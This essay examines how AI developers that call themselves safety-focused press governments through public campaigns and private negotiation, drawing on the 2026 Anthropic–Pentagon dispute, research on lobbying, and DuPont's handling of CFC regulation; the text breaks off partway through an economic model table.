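# Public advocacy and private negotiation by safety-focused AI developers

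## Public campaigns, private talks and what makes a government commitment last

Some companies that build advanced AI say that safety is central to their purpose. They press the governments that regulate them and buy from them to adopt safety measures, mainly by arguing in public and negotiating in private. In 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, did both. It publicly refused contract terms that would have let the Pentagon use Claude for "all lawful purposes", and in March the Pentagon labelled it a supply chain risk. The government had previously used that power against vendors linked to adversaries, such as China's Huawei (Rosen, *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*). A federal appeals court let the label stand on 25 September (Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Four days later Anthropic's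 chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House alongside President Trump and leaders of rival companies. Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

### The two channels and the mixtures between them

Political scientists distinguish inside from outside lobbying. Tresch's encyclopedia entry *Outside Lobbying* (2021) defines inside lobbying as influencing policymakers through direct interaction, and outside lobbying as influencing them indirectly by mobilising public opinion. Inside lobbying, or private access, includes calling civil servants, sitting on advisory boards and meeting legislators. Outside lobbying, or public campaigning, includes press conferences, open letters, petitions and demonstrations. Lawsuits and election spending also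 count as public campaigning, since they put a dispute before judges or voters. The two categories overlap slightly. Tresch lists parliamentary hearings under inside lobbying, but a televised hearing also reaches voters.

Scholars long regarded outside lobbying as a fallback for groups that could not get a meeting, but the evidence Tresch reviews suggests that most groups add some public tactics to their usual private ones. A developer that has access to the White House and also publishes essays and gives interviews is therefore behaving much as other well-connected interests do.

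Most of the difficulty in working out what produced a result comes from efforts that mix public and private advocacy. A developer may privately ask a bill's sponsor for amendments, then publicly endorse the bill once it gets them. Outsiders may credit the endorsement with the outcome, although the bargaining happened earlier and may have weakened the bill as easily as saved it. A private meeting can also lead to a public statement by the official. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* describes how an advocacy group, not a developer, briefs British parliamentarians individually about the risk of human extinction from AI, then asks each to publicly support binding regulation.

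Private talks also leak. In August 2026 the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others about the rules for frontier models, the most capable models of their time. The government kept the resulting rulebook private, which annoyed smaller AI companies, but Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported what sources said about it. Public pressure can also reopen a private deal. OpenAI signed a contract with the Pentagon as Anthropic's collapsed. After a backlash, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set about amending the agreement, which he said looked "opportunistic and sloppy" (Chatham House, *Anthropic's feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance*, 2026).

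### Who claims to be safety-focused

A safety-focused developer is a company that builds advanced AI and publicly describes safety as central to its purpose, a label companies give themselves. Anthropic makes the claim most explicitly. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes the company's aim as a "race to the top", in which a careful company succeeds commercially and rivals have to compete on safety. OpenAI makes a similar claim. On the day of the White House accord, Altman said in a television interview that the company was "pacing our progress", which sometimes meant not training a model. Rugaber and colleagues report that OpenAI had halted the rollout of a new model the day before over safety concerns.

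Critics dispute the label "safety-focused" for two different reasons. Some think the warnings are a sales technique or a way to burden competitors, and Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's advocacy has brought accusations of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture (rules that end up serving the companies they should restrain). Others think the companies do less than their language implies. SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, gave Anthropic 35% in its 2024 ratings. *Best practices already exist* cites that score, which is now old, as a sign of how little even a comparatively careful company was doing. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes an Anthropic submission urging the US government to "identify and eliminate regulatory and procedural barriers to rapid AI deployment". This is weaker evidence than it first appears, because the phrase could just as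 well refer to the government's own use of AI as to rules on developers, and Anthropic also proposed that federal agencies build the capacity to assess powerful models quickly.

The label "safety-focused" is best treated as a claim that a company's lobbying can support or undermine. A developer that says it wants binding rules on itself should ask for them both in public and in private talks with governments, though the private talks are harder for outsiders to check.

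### Four views of how developers should press governments

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns of human extinction from advanced AI, wants people to say what they believe "loudly and often". Part of his argument in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* is that listeners take their cue from the speaker, so someone who raises the danger with embarrassment encourages officials to find it embarrassing. He applies this to people who work in AI policy too, perhaps especially to them. The political case for speaking publicly is older. A campaign draws attention to an issue, shows politicians that citizens may vote on it, and leaves a record that journalists, courts and later governments can compare with what a company or an official does next. A public refusal can also be a costly signal, an act whose losses an insincere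 actor would not accept. Anthropic's refusal put a $200 million contract at risk, which makes it hard to dismiss as marketing alone. But Soares argues from his own experience of conversations, and he does not run a company that sells to the government. A developer that does risks punishment from officials angered by its public criticism.

Fewer essays argue for private negotiation, since people who depend on discretion gain little by advertising it. The argument for it is that it lets officials save face. An official who grants a private request can present the result as the government's own policy. If the company has already demanded the same thing publicly, the official appears to have given way, and other companies will notice. Lobbying research gives this argument some indirect support. Tresch reports a warning from other scholars that groups may damage their private dealings if they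 campaign publicly at the same time. The political scientists Andreas Dür and Gemma Mateo found in *Insiders versus Outsiders* (2016) that well-connected groups, above all business, manage to shape policy when the public is hard to mobilise. Neither source shows that private access works because it saves face. It might work for other reasons, such as officials needing technical information that only the company has.

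Private bargaining can win concessions from a government. When the Pentagon awarded Anthropic its contract in July 2025, it accepted the company's restrictions on how the military could use Claude. But outsiders often cannot see what has been agreed. Rosen makes this complaint about OpenAI's Pentagon agreement, whose safeguards the two sides negotiated quickly, behind closed doors and without congressional oversight, in a contract that neither had released.

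A third group would use both channels in sequence, but its members disagree about which should come first. In *The Spectre haunting the AI Safety Community*, Gabriel Alfour, who supports ControlAI's campaign, argues for openly informing politicians about extinction risk first, and considering "practical compromises" only when all of them have heard the case. *Lobbying, inside and out* (Wolton, 2021) could support the opposite order. It presents a mathematical model in which a politician chooses how far a reform should go while two interest groups, one for the reform and one against, lobby over it. Private lobbying tilts the content of the proposal, and public lobbying affects whether it survives. A developer that took the model as advice might settle the text privately and then campaign for its passage. But in the model, private spending is associated with compromise, which benefits the group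 defending the status quo, while public activity is associated with comprehensive reform. In practice, officials who expect a company to go public later may also offer it less in private.

The fourth view is that companies should not steer their own regulation at all. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how capture can happen without bad faith. Lawmakers know that they do not understand the technology, so they turn to the dominant companies, which understand it but have an interest in how it is regulated. *The Closing Window* (2026) predicts that AI companies will lobby against restraint because their leaders believe in the technology's benefits and stand to gain enormously from building it. Alex Pascal, executive director of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, comes close to this position. He told Rugaber and colleagues, in response to the White House accord, that only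 legal liability, regulation and a change in the competitive race would reduce the harm to Americans.

The obvious objection to limiting the companies' influence is that they do hold much of the relevant knowledge. Amodei argues in an essay on AI legislation that regulators often lack the information to weigh complicated trade-offs, and that a law written too early could impose burdens while missing the worst risks. He has an interest in saying so, but the problem is real. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) treats heavy influence by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as a form of capture, yet still recommends that AI makers take part in lobbying, with workers as a counterweight. Much of the disagreement would go away if independent testers or government institutes could supply the expertise instead, which depends partly on how much access the companies give them.

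### Promises, rules and who can undo them

News reports use "commitment" for three different things. One is a set of promises by companies to a government, such as the September 2026 accord. Its signatories promised, among other things, to have an independent external auditor assess their internal controls. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the accord as a continuation of self-regulation. No law enforces such voluntary commitments, and a company that makes one may receive nothing in return.

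When the Pentagon accepted Anthropic's restrictions in 2025, it made a promise to one company about how it would use that company's models. Another supplier could agree to different terms, and OpenAI accepted the "any lawful purposes" language, with safeguards of its own. By contrast, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act bind every developer within their scope, including those that opposed them. Both laws require transparency about safety practices, and Amodei says in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Anthropic helped pass them.

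A measure that starts as a company's pledge can later become law. In September 2026 Amodei unilaterally committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, and called on governments to require the same of other frontier companies. If a legislature did so, the access Anthropic pledged would become a legal requirement for those companies.

For comparing strategies, a durable commitment is a government's undertaking on AI safety that is hard to undo, carries a consequence for breach and survives a change of officials. A company's pledge does not qualify, however sincere, because the government has undertaken nothing. The durability of a government's commitment depends a good deal on its legal form. In the United States, the usual forms rank roughly as follows, from hardest to easiest to undo.

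| Legal form | Who can undo it | What that takes |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | The legislature; a court, if the statute is unconstitutional; for a state law, also Congress | A new vote and normally the executive's signature, or a successful lawsuit |
| Regulation | The agency that issued it, the legislature or a court | For the agency, usually a public rulemaking with reasons that can withstand a lawsuit |
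| Executive order | The president in office | A signature |
| Contract clause | Both parties by agreement; the government alone, by ending the contract | Negotiation, or notice and perhaps a payment |
| Pledge | The company that made it | A decision, at some cost in reputation |

The ranking is approximate, especially in the middle. A company can sue for breach while a contract lasts, but usually has no such claim under an executive order. Contracts still rank below executive orders because they expire, cover only one supplier and depend on a customer that can go elsewhere. Internal policies belong near executive orders. One example is the Pentagon directive requiring rigorous testing of lethal autonomous weapons before deployment, which Rosen stresses is policy, not statute.

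Anthropic's restrictions show how quickly a contractual protection can fail. About six months after accepting them, the Pentagon told its staff in a strategy memorandum to add an "any lawful use" clause to all contracts within 180 days. No legislature voted on the change. Chatham House observes that the most consequential decisions about military and surveillance uses of AI are being made in contract negotiations. That places these decisions near the bottom of the table.

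Congress can override even a state statute through preemption, in which a federal rule displaces state rules on the same subject. A developer that helps pass a law in California may therefore have to campaign again in Washington. A weak statute may also outlast a strict contract clause but do less while both are in force. Amodei himself now considers transparency laws insufficient and wants the government to be able to block the release of dangerous models.

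### Comparing one case with another

There is no reason to expect one strategy to win everywhere. De Bruycker and Beyers (2018), in *Lobbying strategies and success*, found that in European Union lawmaking neither channel was inherently more successful, and that results depended on the issue and on which other tactics a group used. Each case therefore has to answer the same questions:

- What did the developer ask for?
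- Through which channel did it ask?
- What did it obtain?
- Who can undo the result?
- What did it cost, and who paid?

The hardest question is whether public campaigning or private negotiation produced a concession. When a company does both at the same time, a concession that follows a speech is weak evidence that the speech caused it. Better evidence would be successive drafts of the text, accounts from both the company and the government, or a comparable company that didn't campaign and received the same terms. Often none of this is public, so the cause is unknown.

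What the developer asked for deserves almost as much attention, because a company can request several things and publicise only the one it gets. Evidence of the request has to come from documents written before the outcome, where they exist, because a later announcement of success is a poor substitute.

The risks of public campaigns and private talks fall on different people. A developer can lose credibility by signing a weak pledge or by asking for rules in public and resisting them in private. Secrecy harms voters and smaller competitors, who cannot object to terms they have not seen. Retaliation, meaning government action that punishes a company for its speech or its bargaining position, mainly harms the company, and the extent of the harm can remain uncertain for a long time. In August, Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*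 that a California judge had found one of the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic to be "unlawful retaliation". A month later, the appeals court in Washington upheld a separate measure. On 20 November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full appeals court would probably rehear that case, but the court had not yet decided whether to do so.

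## What studies of lobbying find

For decades political scientists struggled to show that lobbying changes what governments do, although much of the public took it for granted. In *How Lobbying Matters*, Garlick, Junk and Brown (2025) review newer work and conclude that better data and methods have allowed researchers to show this within the last ten years. They describe three routes to influence: lobbyists exchange money for access and influence, change officials' positions by giving them information, and mobilise citizens or build coalitions. Lobbyists offer money and information mainly through private access, while mobilising citizens takes a public campaign. Private and public lobbying can therefore both work, and most of the studies below try to establish when.

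### Why lobbying is hard to measure

Kalla and Broockman (2016), in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, explain why donations may not be the reason legislators are friendliest to the groups that donate to them. Groups probably give to legislators who already agree with them, and legislators probably prefer to meet groups they agree with, so donations and access would go together even if the money bought nothing. Donations could also be winning a lot of support while the data show no link, if groups give mostly to legislators whose support is in doubt and neglect their reliable allies.

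Groups choose where and how to lobby partly by their chance of winning, so the cases in which they used a tactic differ from the cases in which they did not. This selection problem also affects comparisons of public and private strategies. A company that gets what it wants privately has no reason to campaign in public. If companies mostly go public after private talks fail, public campaigns will look ineffective even where they help. The bias runs the other way if companies mostly endorse bills that are about to pass anyway, because their campaigns will then appear to have caused results that they did not.

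Kalla and Broockman avoided the problem, for one tactic, by running a field experiment. In the summer of 2013, CREDO Action, a liberal American campaign group, was seeking support for a bill to ban a chemical. It asked the offices of 191 members of the House of Representatives to meet about a dozen of its local members. The representatives were all from one party, and none had yet cosponsored the bill. All the prospective attendees had donated to political campaigns, but CREDO revealed this to only 64 offices, chosen at random. Its emails to those offices described the attendees as "local campaign donors", and its emails to the other 127 called them "local constituents". The requests were otherwise the same, and CREDO's staff answered follow-up questions from a script.

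| Most senior person the group met | Offices told "constituents" | Offices told "donors" |
|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| Chief of staff or higher | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Legislative director, deputy chief of staff or higher | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Anyone at all | 43.3% | 48.4% |

Donors were only slightly more likely than constituents to get a meeting, and that difference could easily be due to chance. But donors met senior people more often, reaching a member of Congress or a chief of staff in 8 of 64 offices, compared with 3 of 127 for constituents. These counts are small, but chance alone would produce a gap this large less than one time in a hundred.

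The experiment measured access and did not test whether the meetings changed anyone's position on the bill. The emails also did not identify the attendees as donors to the legislator in question, so a large cheque handed over in person may well have a bigger effect. Kalla and Broockman acknowledge that offices may instead have taken the mention of donations as a sign that the group cared more about the issue.

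*Learning by lobbying* (2025) treats lobbying partly as a way for interest groups to learn what politicians want and to build relationships that help them later, so a meeting can be worthwhile even if the official concedes nothing. In this theoretical account, groups must give up more to learn about politicians who have strong reputations to protect. Learning is also less valuable when many actors can veto a change, because lobbyists have less opportunity to use what they learn. If the theory is right, a company has a reason to cultivate newly elected politicians, who often have no long record to judge them by.

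Evidence that information itself changes policy is harder to summarise. *Informational lobbying*, a literature review on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good, reports 85% confidence that lobbying with information can shift policy from where it would otherwise have gone. That figure is the reviewer's judgement of the literature, not the share of lobbying efforts that succeed.

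### How public attention changes what business can get

*Quiet Politics and Business Power* (Culpepper, 2011) argues that the power of business depends heavily on an issue's salience, meaning how much attention the public pays to it. The book compares the rules in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands on hostile takeovers, in which one company buys another against the wishes of its managers. Takeovers can cause layoffs and undo long-standing compromises between managers and workers, but voters seldom follow the subject. Parties and legislatures mostly stayed out of it, and organised managers made the rules. Culpepper attributes the managers' success to their lobbying capacity and the deference of legislators, and little of it to campaign donations. Morgan and Ibsen (2021), in *Quiet Politics and the power of business*, quote his summary that "business power goes down as political salience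 goes up".

A close comparison of four countries can show how managers obtained their rules, but not how often business wins in general. In *American Business and Political Power* (2000), Smith looked for a general pattern in American lawmaking since the Second World War, using the positions of the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's best-known business lobby. He examined well over two thousand issues, according to the policy journal *American Affairs*. Smith found that a united business community tends to lose in the legislature unless the public is on its side. The issues that unite business, such as tax rates, air pollution and product liability, are also the ones the press covers most, so voters hear about them and politicians worry about the next election.

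Smith studied issues on which business was united, and most of these drew public attention. His finding therefore does not show that companies are weak when one of them wants an obscure clause changed, and it fits Culpepper's argument reasonably well. Smith also thinks corporations gain most when they work with think tanks to shape what Americans believe government should do, which is a public but slow strategy.

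Businesses sometimes win through public lobbying too. After the 2008 financial crisis, the European Union rewrote its rules on how much capital banks must hold. German business lobbyists, with support from other countries, won more favourable treatment for bank loans to small and medium-sized companies than the international Basel III standard offered. Keller (2018), in *Noisy business politics*, attributes this success to public lobbying and rejects regulatory capture and quiet dealing among financial experts as explanations. It probably helped that smaller companies stood to benefit, since a politician can defend cheaper credit for a family firm more easily than a concession to a bank.

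*Business lobbying under salience* (Kastner 2017) follows the fight over a European tax on financial transactions. The financial industry was on the defensive during the crisis. As the crisis faded, the industry recovered and sought to weaken the proposed directive by linking its objections to broader social goals, circulating scientific evidence and recruiting businesses outside finance. Industry groups combined quiet and noisy tactics. A company or campaign that wins a promise during a scare may therefore have to defend it later, when fewer people are watching and opponents have found better arguments.

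In *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, Culpepper (2021) revised his earlier account for a period of populist politics. Backroom deals have survived, but populist parties attack the expertise and elite connections that made such deals look legitimate. Business associations have also become more divided, and single companies, especially the technology giants, increasingly lobby for themselves, which makes them easier to separate. When the British government made clear after the financial crisis that it would impose structural reforms on large banks, each bank turned to its own problems and their common front broke up. In Hungary, Viktor Orbán's government imposed punishing taxes on foreign banks but kept its bargains with German carmakers, whose investment the country's growth depended on. A company's protection from an unfriendly government may depend on how much that government needs that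 particular company.

### The advantage of existing policy

Attention and money both predict less than one might expect about whether policy changes at all. The best evidence comes from *Lobbying and Policy Change*, by Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009). They asked Washington lobbyists to name the most recent federal issue they had worked on, whereas most earlier work had studied famous fights or recorded votes. They drew the lobbyists from disclosure reports, so issues that attracted more lobbying were more likely to enter the sample. The sample had 98 issues and 214 "sides", where a side is everyone who wanted the same outcome, whether or not they worked together. The researchers interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002, and followed each issue for about four years.

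Policy stayed the same on almost seven in ten issues after two years and on about six in ten after four. Over the four years, significant policy changes outnumbered modest ones by more than two to one.

The side with more resources won between 45% and 56% of the time, depending on which resource the researchers counted. This does not mean that money is useless, because rich groups often shared a side with poor ones, and a strong push for change tended to bring out strong opponents. Only 19 of the 98 issues had a large imbalance in resources. Defenders of existing policy had the advantage in seven of those and kept the policy in six. Groups seeking change got some of it in five of the twelve cases where they had the advantage.

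The researchers also estimated each side's chances while holding other factors constant. For a side defending existing policy, moving from the 20th to the 80th percentile in resources relative to its opponents raised the predicted chance of success after two years from 76% to 94%. For a side seeking change, the same move raised the chance from 17% to 32%. After four years, the effect was weaker for sides defending existing policy and had disappeared for those seeking change. The White House's position had a much larger effect than resources did.

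| Side | What the White House was doing | Predicted chance of success after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Defending existing policy | Not pushing for change | 88% |
| Defending existing policy | Pushing for change | 29% |
| Seeking change | Not defending existing policy | 24% |
| Seeking change | Defending existing policy | 6% |

These estimates rest on few cases, since the administration actively pushed for change on only 12 issues and actively defended existing policy on 18. Presidents also choose which issues to take up, presumably based in part on whether they can win, so the selection problem applies to them as well. Even so, the gap is wide enough that a company asking for a new rule should care more about whether the administration opposes the rule than about outspending its rivals.

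Salience was almost unrelated to whether policy changed. The correlation was 0.04 after two years and 0.11 after four, and neither figure was statistically distinguishable from zero. Policy did change significantly on four very prominent issues, but three of them were major presidential initiatives and probably drew attention for that reason. These results are compatible with Culpepper's argument, because he asks who gets their way when the public is watching, and a deadlock can suit business very well.

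In an earlier paper on the same issues as this study, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2006) report that supporters of existing policy lobby far less than challengers but win more often. Because of this selection effect, someone who only counted meetings and press releases might conclude that lobbying lowers the chance of winning, when those supporters simply had less need to lobby.

### When going public helps

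De Bruycker and Beyers found that neither public nor private lobbying is inherently better, based on more than 200 interviews with people who worked on 78 European Union legislative proposals and an extensive analysis of media coverage. Public lobbying succeeded when the lobbyist's position had popular endorsement in media debates and when the lobbyist worked in a coalition with other organised interests. However, the coverage a position receives is only a rough guide to what voters think. Groups that know their position is popular are also more likely to seek coverage, so part of the apparent effect of going public may be due to the position's popularity.

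In *David and Goliath in Brussels*, De Bruycker (2016) advises groups with unpopular positions that they generally do better behind the scenes. In separate work on 125 European legislative cases from 2008 to 2010, De Bruycker found that media attention helps lobbyists only if they manage to present their position as being in the public interest.

In one of the American cases, a powerful lobby could not do this. Banks wanted to limit the expansion of credit unions, which are non-profit lenders owned by their members. The banks had money, contacts in every congressional district and a large donations operation, but the credit unions, which had a small-town image and a federal regulator on their side, often won. A banking lobbyist told Baumgartner and colleagues that his organisation had realised it "could not win by going to the public". It then tried to persuade newspaper editorial boards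 and failed because, he said, "no one wants to tax mom and pop".

A safety-focused developer could make either kind of request. A demand that AI companies test their models before release is easy to present as being in the public interest, while a demand for an exemption from liability is much harder to present that way. De Bruycker's results suggest that a company wanting both would publicise the first and pursue the second in private.

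### Cheap talk and costly signals

When a company asks for regulation, officials have to judge whether it is sincere. The company may believe its technology is dangerous, or it may want to improve its reputation, burden smaller rivals or head off a strong rule with a weak one. Economists call a statement cheap talk if it is as easy to make when false as when true. Cheap talk can still be informative, especially when speaker and listener want similar things, but an insincere company can copy it far more easily than a costly signal, such as giving up a contract.

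The size of the difference can be worked out with an example. The numbers here are purely illustrative. An official thinks it equally likely that a company is sincere or self-interested. Sincere companies endorse a certain safety bill 90% of the time, and self-interested companies endorse it 60% of the time because it makes them look responsible. The official can revise the odds with one multiplication:

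odds after the act = odds before × (rate among sincere companies ÷ rate among self-interested companies)

The odds that a company is sincere begin at 1 to 1. An endorsement multiplies them by 90/60, or 1.5, which raises the probability of sincerity to 60%. For example, if 90 of 100 sincere companies and 60 of 100 self-interested companies endorse the bill, 90 of the 150 endorsers are sincere.

Suppose the companies that endorsed the bill must then choose between their stated principles and a large contract. Half of the sincere companies give up the contract, but only 5% of the self-interested ones do. Giving up the contract therefore multiplies the odds that a company is sincere by 10, to 15 to 1, or a probability of about 94%. In the population of 200, 45 sincere companies and 3 self-interested ones have both endorsed the bill and given up the contract.

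The official also learns something when a company keeps the contract. Of the endorsers that keep it, 45 are sincere and 57 are not, so the probability of sincerity falls from 60% to about 44%. The drop is fairly small because half of the sincere companies in this example also keep the contract.

The second step depends heavily on the 5%. If a quarter of self-interested companies would also give up the contract, perhaps because the publicity wins customers or helps them recruit, the probability rises only to 75%. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms was costly in this sense, but how much it proves depends on what the company could expect to gain elsewhere by refusing.

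Experiments on political statements by chief executives suggest that taking a public stand can benefit a company commercially. Aaron Chatterji and Michael Toffel studied the opposition of Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, to an Indiana religious freedom law that critics thought would permit discrimination against gay people. They varied what survey respondents read about the law and who was said to have criticized it. Criticism attributed to Cook changed opinion about as much as the same criticism attributed to a politician. Reading about his stand also made people more willing to buy Apple products, especially if they agreed with him. The study measured intentions rather than purchases, and Cook was not asking for regulation of Apple's own products. Still, when a public stand pleases customers, their approval offsets some of what the company loses by taking it, so the stand is weaker evidence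 of sincerity.

A costly signal also doesn't show whether the company is right, since a company can sincerely believe in a bad bill. An official who disagrees with a developer may like the developer less after becoming convinced that it means what it says.

Private lobbying can be credible because lobbyists and officials meet repeatedly over years, and a lobbyist who misleads an office once may not get back in. "My reputation is my most valuable asset", one lobbyist told Baumgartner's team. The researchers argue that this reputation depends partly on consistency. A congressional aide who has taken a lobbyist's argument to the boss does not want to hear a different one on the next visit. An AI company that stressed catastrophic risk in one meeting and the burden of regulation in the next could lose credibility even if no journalist noticed.

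In Stephane Wolton's model of lobbying, private activity affects a bill's content and public activity affects its chance of passing. The politician chooses a policy partly by estimating how hard each interest group would fight in public, so a group that would clearly mount an expensive campaign can get a better bill without mounting one. Spending on private lobbying does not always reflect that estimate, so it may be unrelated to the result even where the groups have great influence. Kalla and Broockman make a similar point about donations, writing that counting only the money groups actually spend would be like police deciding that guns matter little to robbery because robbers seldom fire them.

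It can be hard to tell whether a developer's public advocacy or its private negotiation worked. If officials concede something in private because they fear what the company might say in public, the concession depended on both, but records of meetings and spending will show only the private negotiation.

### Where the findings may not transfer

None of these studies covers AI developers. Most look at companies trying to block a rule, soften it or obtain a favour, whereas a safety-focused developer says it wants rules on itself. When an issue gets little public attention, well-organised businesses with expert knowledge have an advantage. A developer asking for a strict law has that advantage, but so do rivals who oppose the law, and they have the easier task of keeping things as they are. If the law is popular, public attention should help the developer against them.

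A developer seeking the first binding rules in its field also resembles the challengers in the study by Baumgartner and colleagues. Those challengers usually got nothing within four years. Once a law passes, the developer is defending existing policy, and its odds improve. Some companies in the American sample supported regulation, but the rule often applied mainly to others. When the Environmental Protection Agency required less sulphur in petrol at the end of the Clinton administration, carmakers and environmentalists both supported the rule, and the main opponents were the oil refiners who had to comply. An AI company asking for a rule that burdens its competitors more than itself would look the same to outsiders.

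The American study is less informative about some forms of AI policy. Its sampling method favoured issues that involved Congress, and the researchers acknowledge that it may undercount lawsuits and matters handled only by agencies. Such a sample would probably not have included a negotiation over the terms of a military contract. The data are also old, since the American interviews ended in 2002 and De Bruycker's 125 European cases date from 2008 to 2010. Culpepper adds that public attention restrains business only if people have access to the same news, which is less true now than when he wrote his book.

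This research rarely covers retaliation. Studies usually measure whether a group got the policy it wanted, so a group that won its policy and then lost a government contract would count simply as a winner. They can also miss what happens to a policy after the study period ends. For example, in 1997 the senior lawyer at the US Interior Department issued an opinion limiting the land that mining companies could use for processing ore. Environmentalists praised it, and the mining industry won only a narrow exemption from Congress. After George W. Bush took office in 2001, his appointees rescinded the policy.

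Other results from the same sample lasted longer. A law on preventing needle injuries in hospitals passed both houses of Congress without an opposing vote, and nobody had tried to repeal it by the time Baumgartner's team wrote. The Bush administration kept the sulphur rule and extended it to diesel. Both measures had very broad support, and the scientific case for the sulphur rule was hard to dispute. Two examples cannot establish that consensus makes policy last, and people may have agreed on these measures because they were cheap or obviously sensible. Pfaff, Baumgartner and colleagues revisit all 98 issues in *"Lobbying and Policy Change" 20 years later* to see whether the original winners still prevail.

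## Three industries that bargained over their own regulation: CFCs, carbon and drug prices

Statistical studies of lobbying usually follow an issue for only a few years. Case studies can cover decades, though a single case may not be typical. Chemical makers, energy companies and drug companies have all negotiated with American officials over rules for their own products, and the results lasted for very different lengths of time.

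### DuPont and the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) cooled refrigerators, propelled aerosol sprays and cleaned electronic parts. By the mid-1970s the American company DuPont had more than half of US capacity to make them and nearly a quarter of the world's. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that blocks dangerous ultraviolet light. The reaction doesn't use up the chlorine, so a single atom can destroy a great many ozone molecules.

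According to Maxwell and Briscoe's *There's Money in the Air* (1997), DuPont helped pay for research on CFCs and asked Congress and regulators to wait two or three years for the results. It pledged to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment. It also warned that industries connected to CFCs contributed more than $8 billion a year to the American economy.

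In 1975 Johnson Wax announced that it would stop using CFCs in aerosols. Other large companies followed, which put as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. Federal agencies then proposed phasing out most aerosol uses. As a result, American producers had too much capacity, and the real price of CFCs stayed flat for more than a decade. European producers kept selling CFCs for aerosols because their governments rejected the American approach.

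In 1980 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed extending the restrictions to other uses. DuPont helped organise a trade association, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, to oppose the proposal, though little opposition was needed. Public interest had faded, the Reagan administration disliked new regulation, and the National Academy of Sciences cut its estimate of future ozone loss to between 2% and 4%. DuPont stopped funding research on substitutes.

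In 1985 British scientists discovered a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Researchers still disagreed about its cause, but the hole drew more attention to ozone loss than a gradual decline had. The next summer two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, found that growing CFC production would cause significant ozone loss under almost every scenario they tested. Steed and the Alliance's director also expected strict domestic regulation unless the industry acted first. In September 1986 the Alliance announced its support for international limits, and DuPont followed. DuPont had already worked privately to win support from the companies that used CFCs.

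Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, agreeing to halve CFC production by the end of the century. The EPA and environmental groups had wanted a complete phase-out within ten years, while DuPont had preferred a transition of 20 to 30 years. DuPont still opposed deeper cuts in March 1988. *Du Pont*, a critical case study by Greenpeace, quotes a letter of 4 March in which the company's chairman, Richard Heckert, told senators that "scientific evidence does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions". Later that month a scientific panel reported that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere. On 24 March DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs entirely.

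DuPont said it based the decision on science. One of its executives testified to Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects that week. This may well be true, since the announcement closely followed the panel's report and McFarland was the panel's only member from industry. But DuPont had made the more important choice in 1986, when the cause of the ozone hole was still in dispute. Maxwell and Briscoe report that its officials understood by then that a phase-out could help the business.

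DuPont had identified several substitutes by the late 1970s, but they were too toxic or too expensive, so the existence of substitutes cannot by itself explain the choice. It projected that the new chemicals would sell for five to ten times the price of the main CFCs. Customers had no reason to switch while the old ones were available, so DuPont needed government limits to create the market. The old CFCs earned little, whereas the substitutes were difficult to make and only a few large companies could compete to supply them. An international rule would also bind the European producers who had gained when the United States restricted aerosols on its own.

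Maxwell and Briscoe conclude that politics, science and profit were all necessary for the treaty. The evidence supports this, although each factor explains a different part of what happened. The panel's findings best explain why DuPont gave up CFCs in March 1988 and not later. Commercial interest best explains why DuPont, the largest producer, asked for limits at all. Its private work with customers and other producers helped, but became substantial only after public alarm had made some regulation likely.

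The treaty then became stricter than DuPont had wanted. In January 1990 DuPont testified that moving the phase-out to July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption", according to the Cry Wolf Project, a collection of industry warnings about regulation. In June governments agreed in London to end all CFC production by 2000. By 1991 DuPont executives were encouraging the EPA to go faster, and President George H. W. Bush later moved the American deadline to the end of 1995. Congress also taxed the windfall profits on the remaining CFCs and limited HCFCs, substitutes that DuPont had planned to use to meet up to 40% of future demand.

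DuPont got a lasting international rule but lost control of its terms. Once producers had spent heavily on substitutes, they probably had more to lose from a return to CFCs than from a faster phase-out, so the treaty gained defenders in the industry it regulated. According to a case study by the business school INSEAD (2026), DuPont's decision eventually contributed to the healing of the ozone layer, which scientists documented 30 years later.

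### Why some companies support costly rules

Maxwell and Briscoe describe alliances like the one between DuPont and environmentalists as coalitions of "the green and the greedy". Kennard's *The Enemy of My Enemy* (2020) explains when they are likely to form. A regulation usually raises every company's costs, but not equally. If a rival's costs rise enough, a company can gain customers worth more than its own cost of complying.

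Kennard's basic model has two companies selling the same product. Each offers campaign contributions that depend on how strict a policymaker makes the rule, and the two then compete for customers. The arithmetic is easier to see with invented numbers. Suppose the price equals 90 minus the total number of units the companies make, neither has any costs at first, and each chooses the output that earns it the most given what the other makes. Company A's profit under a new rule is then:

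((90 − 2 × A's added cost per unit + B's added cost per unit) ÷ 3)²

| Added cost per unit, A | Added cost per unit, B | Price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 30 | 900 | 900 |
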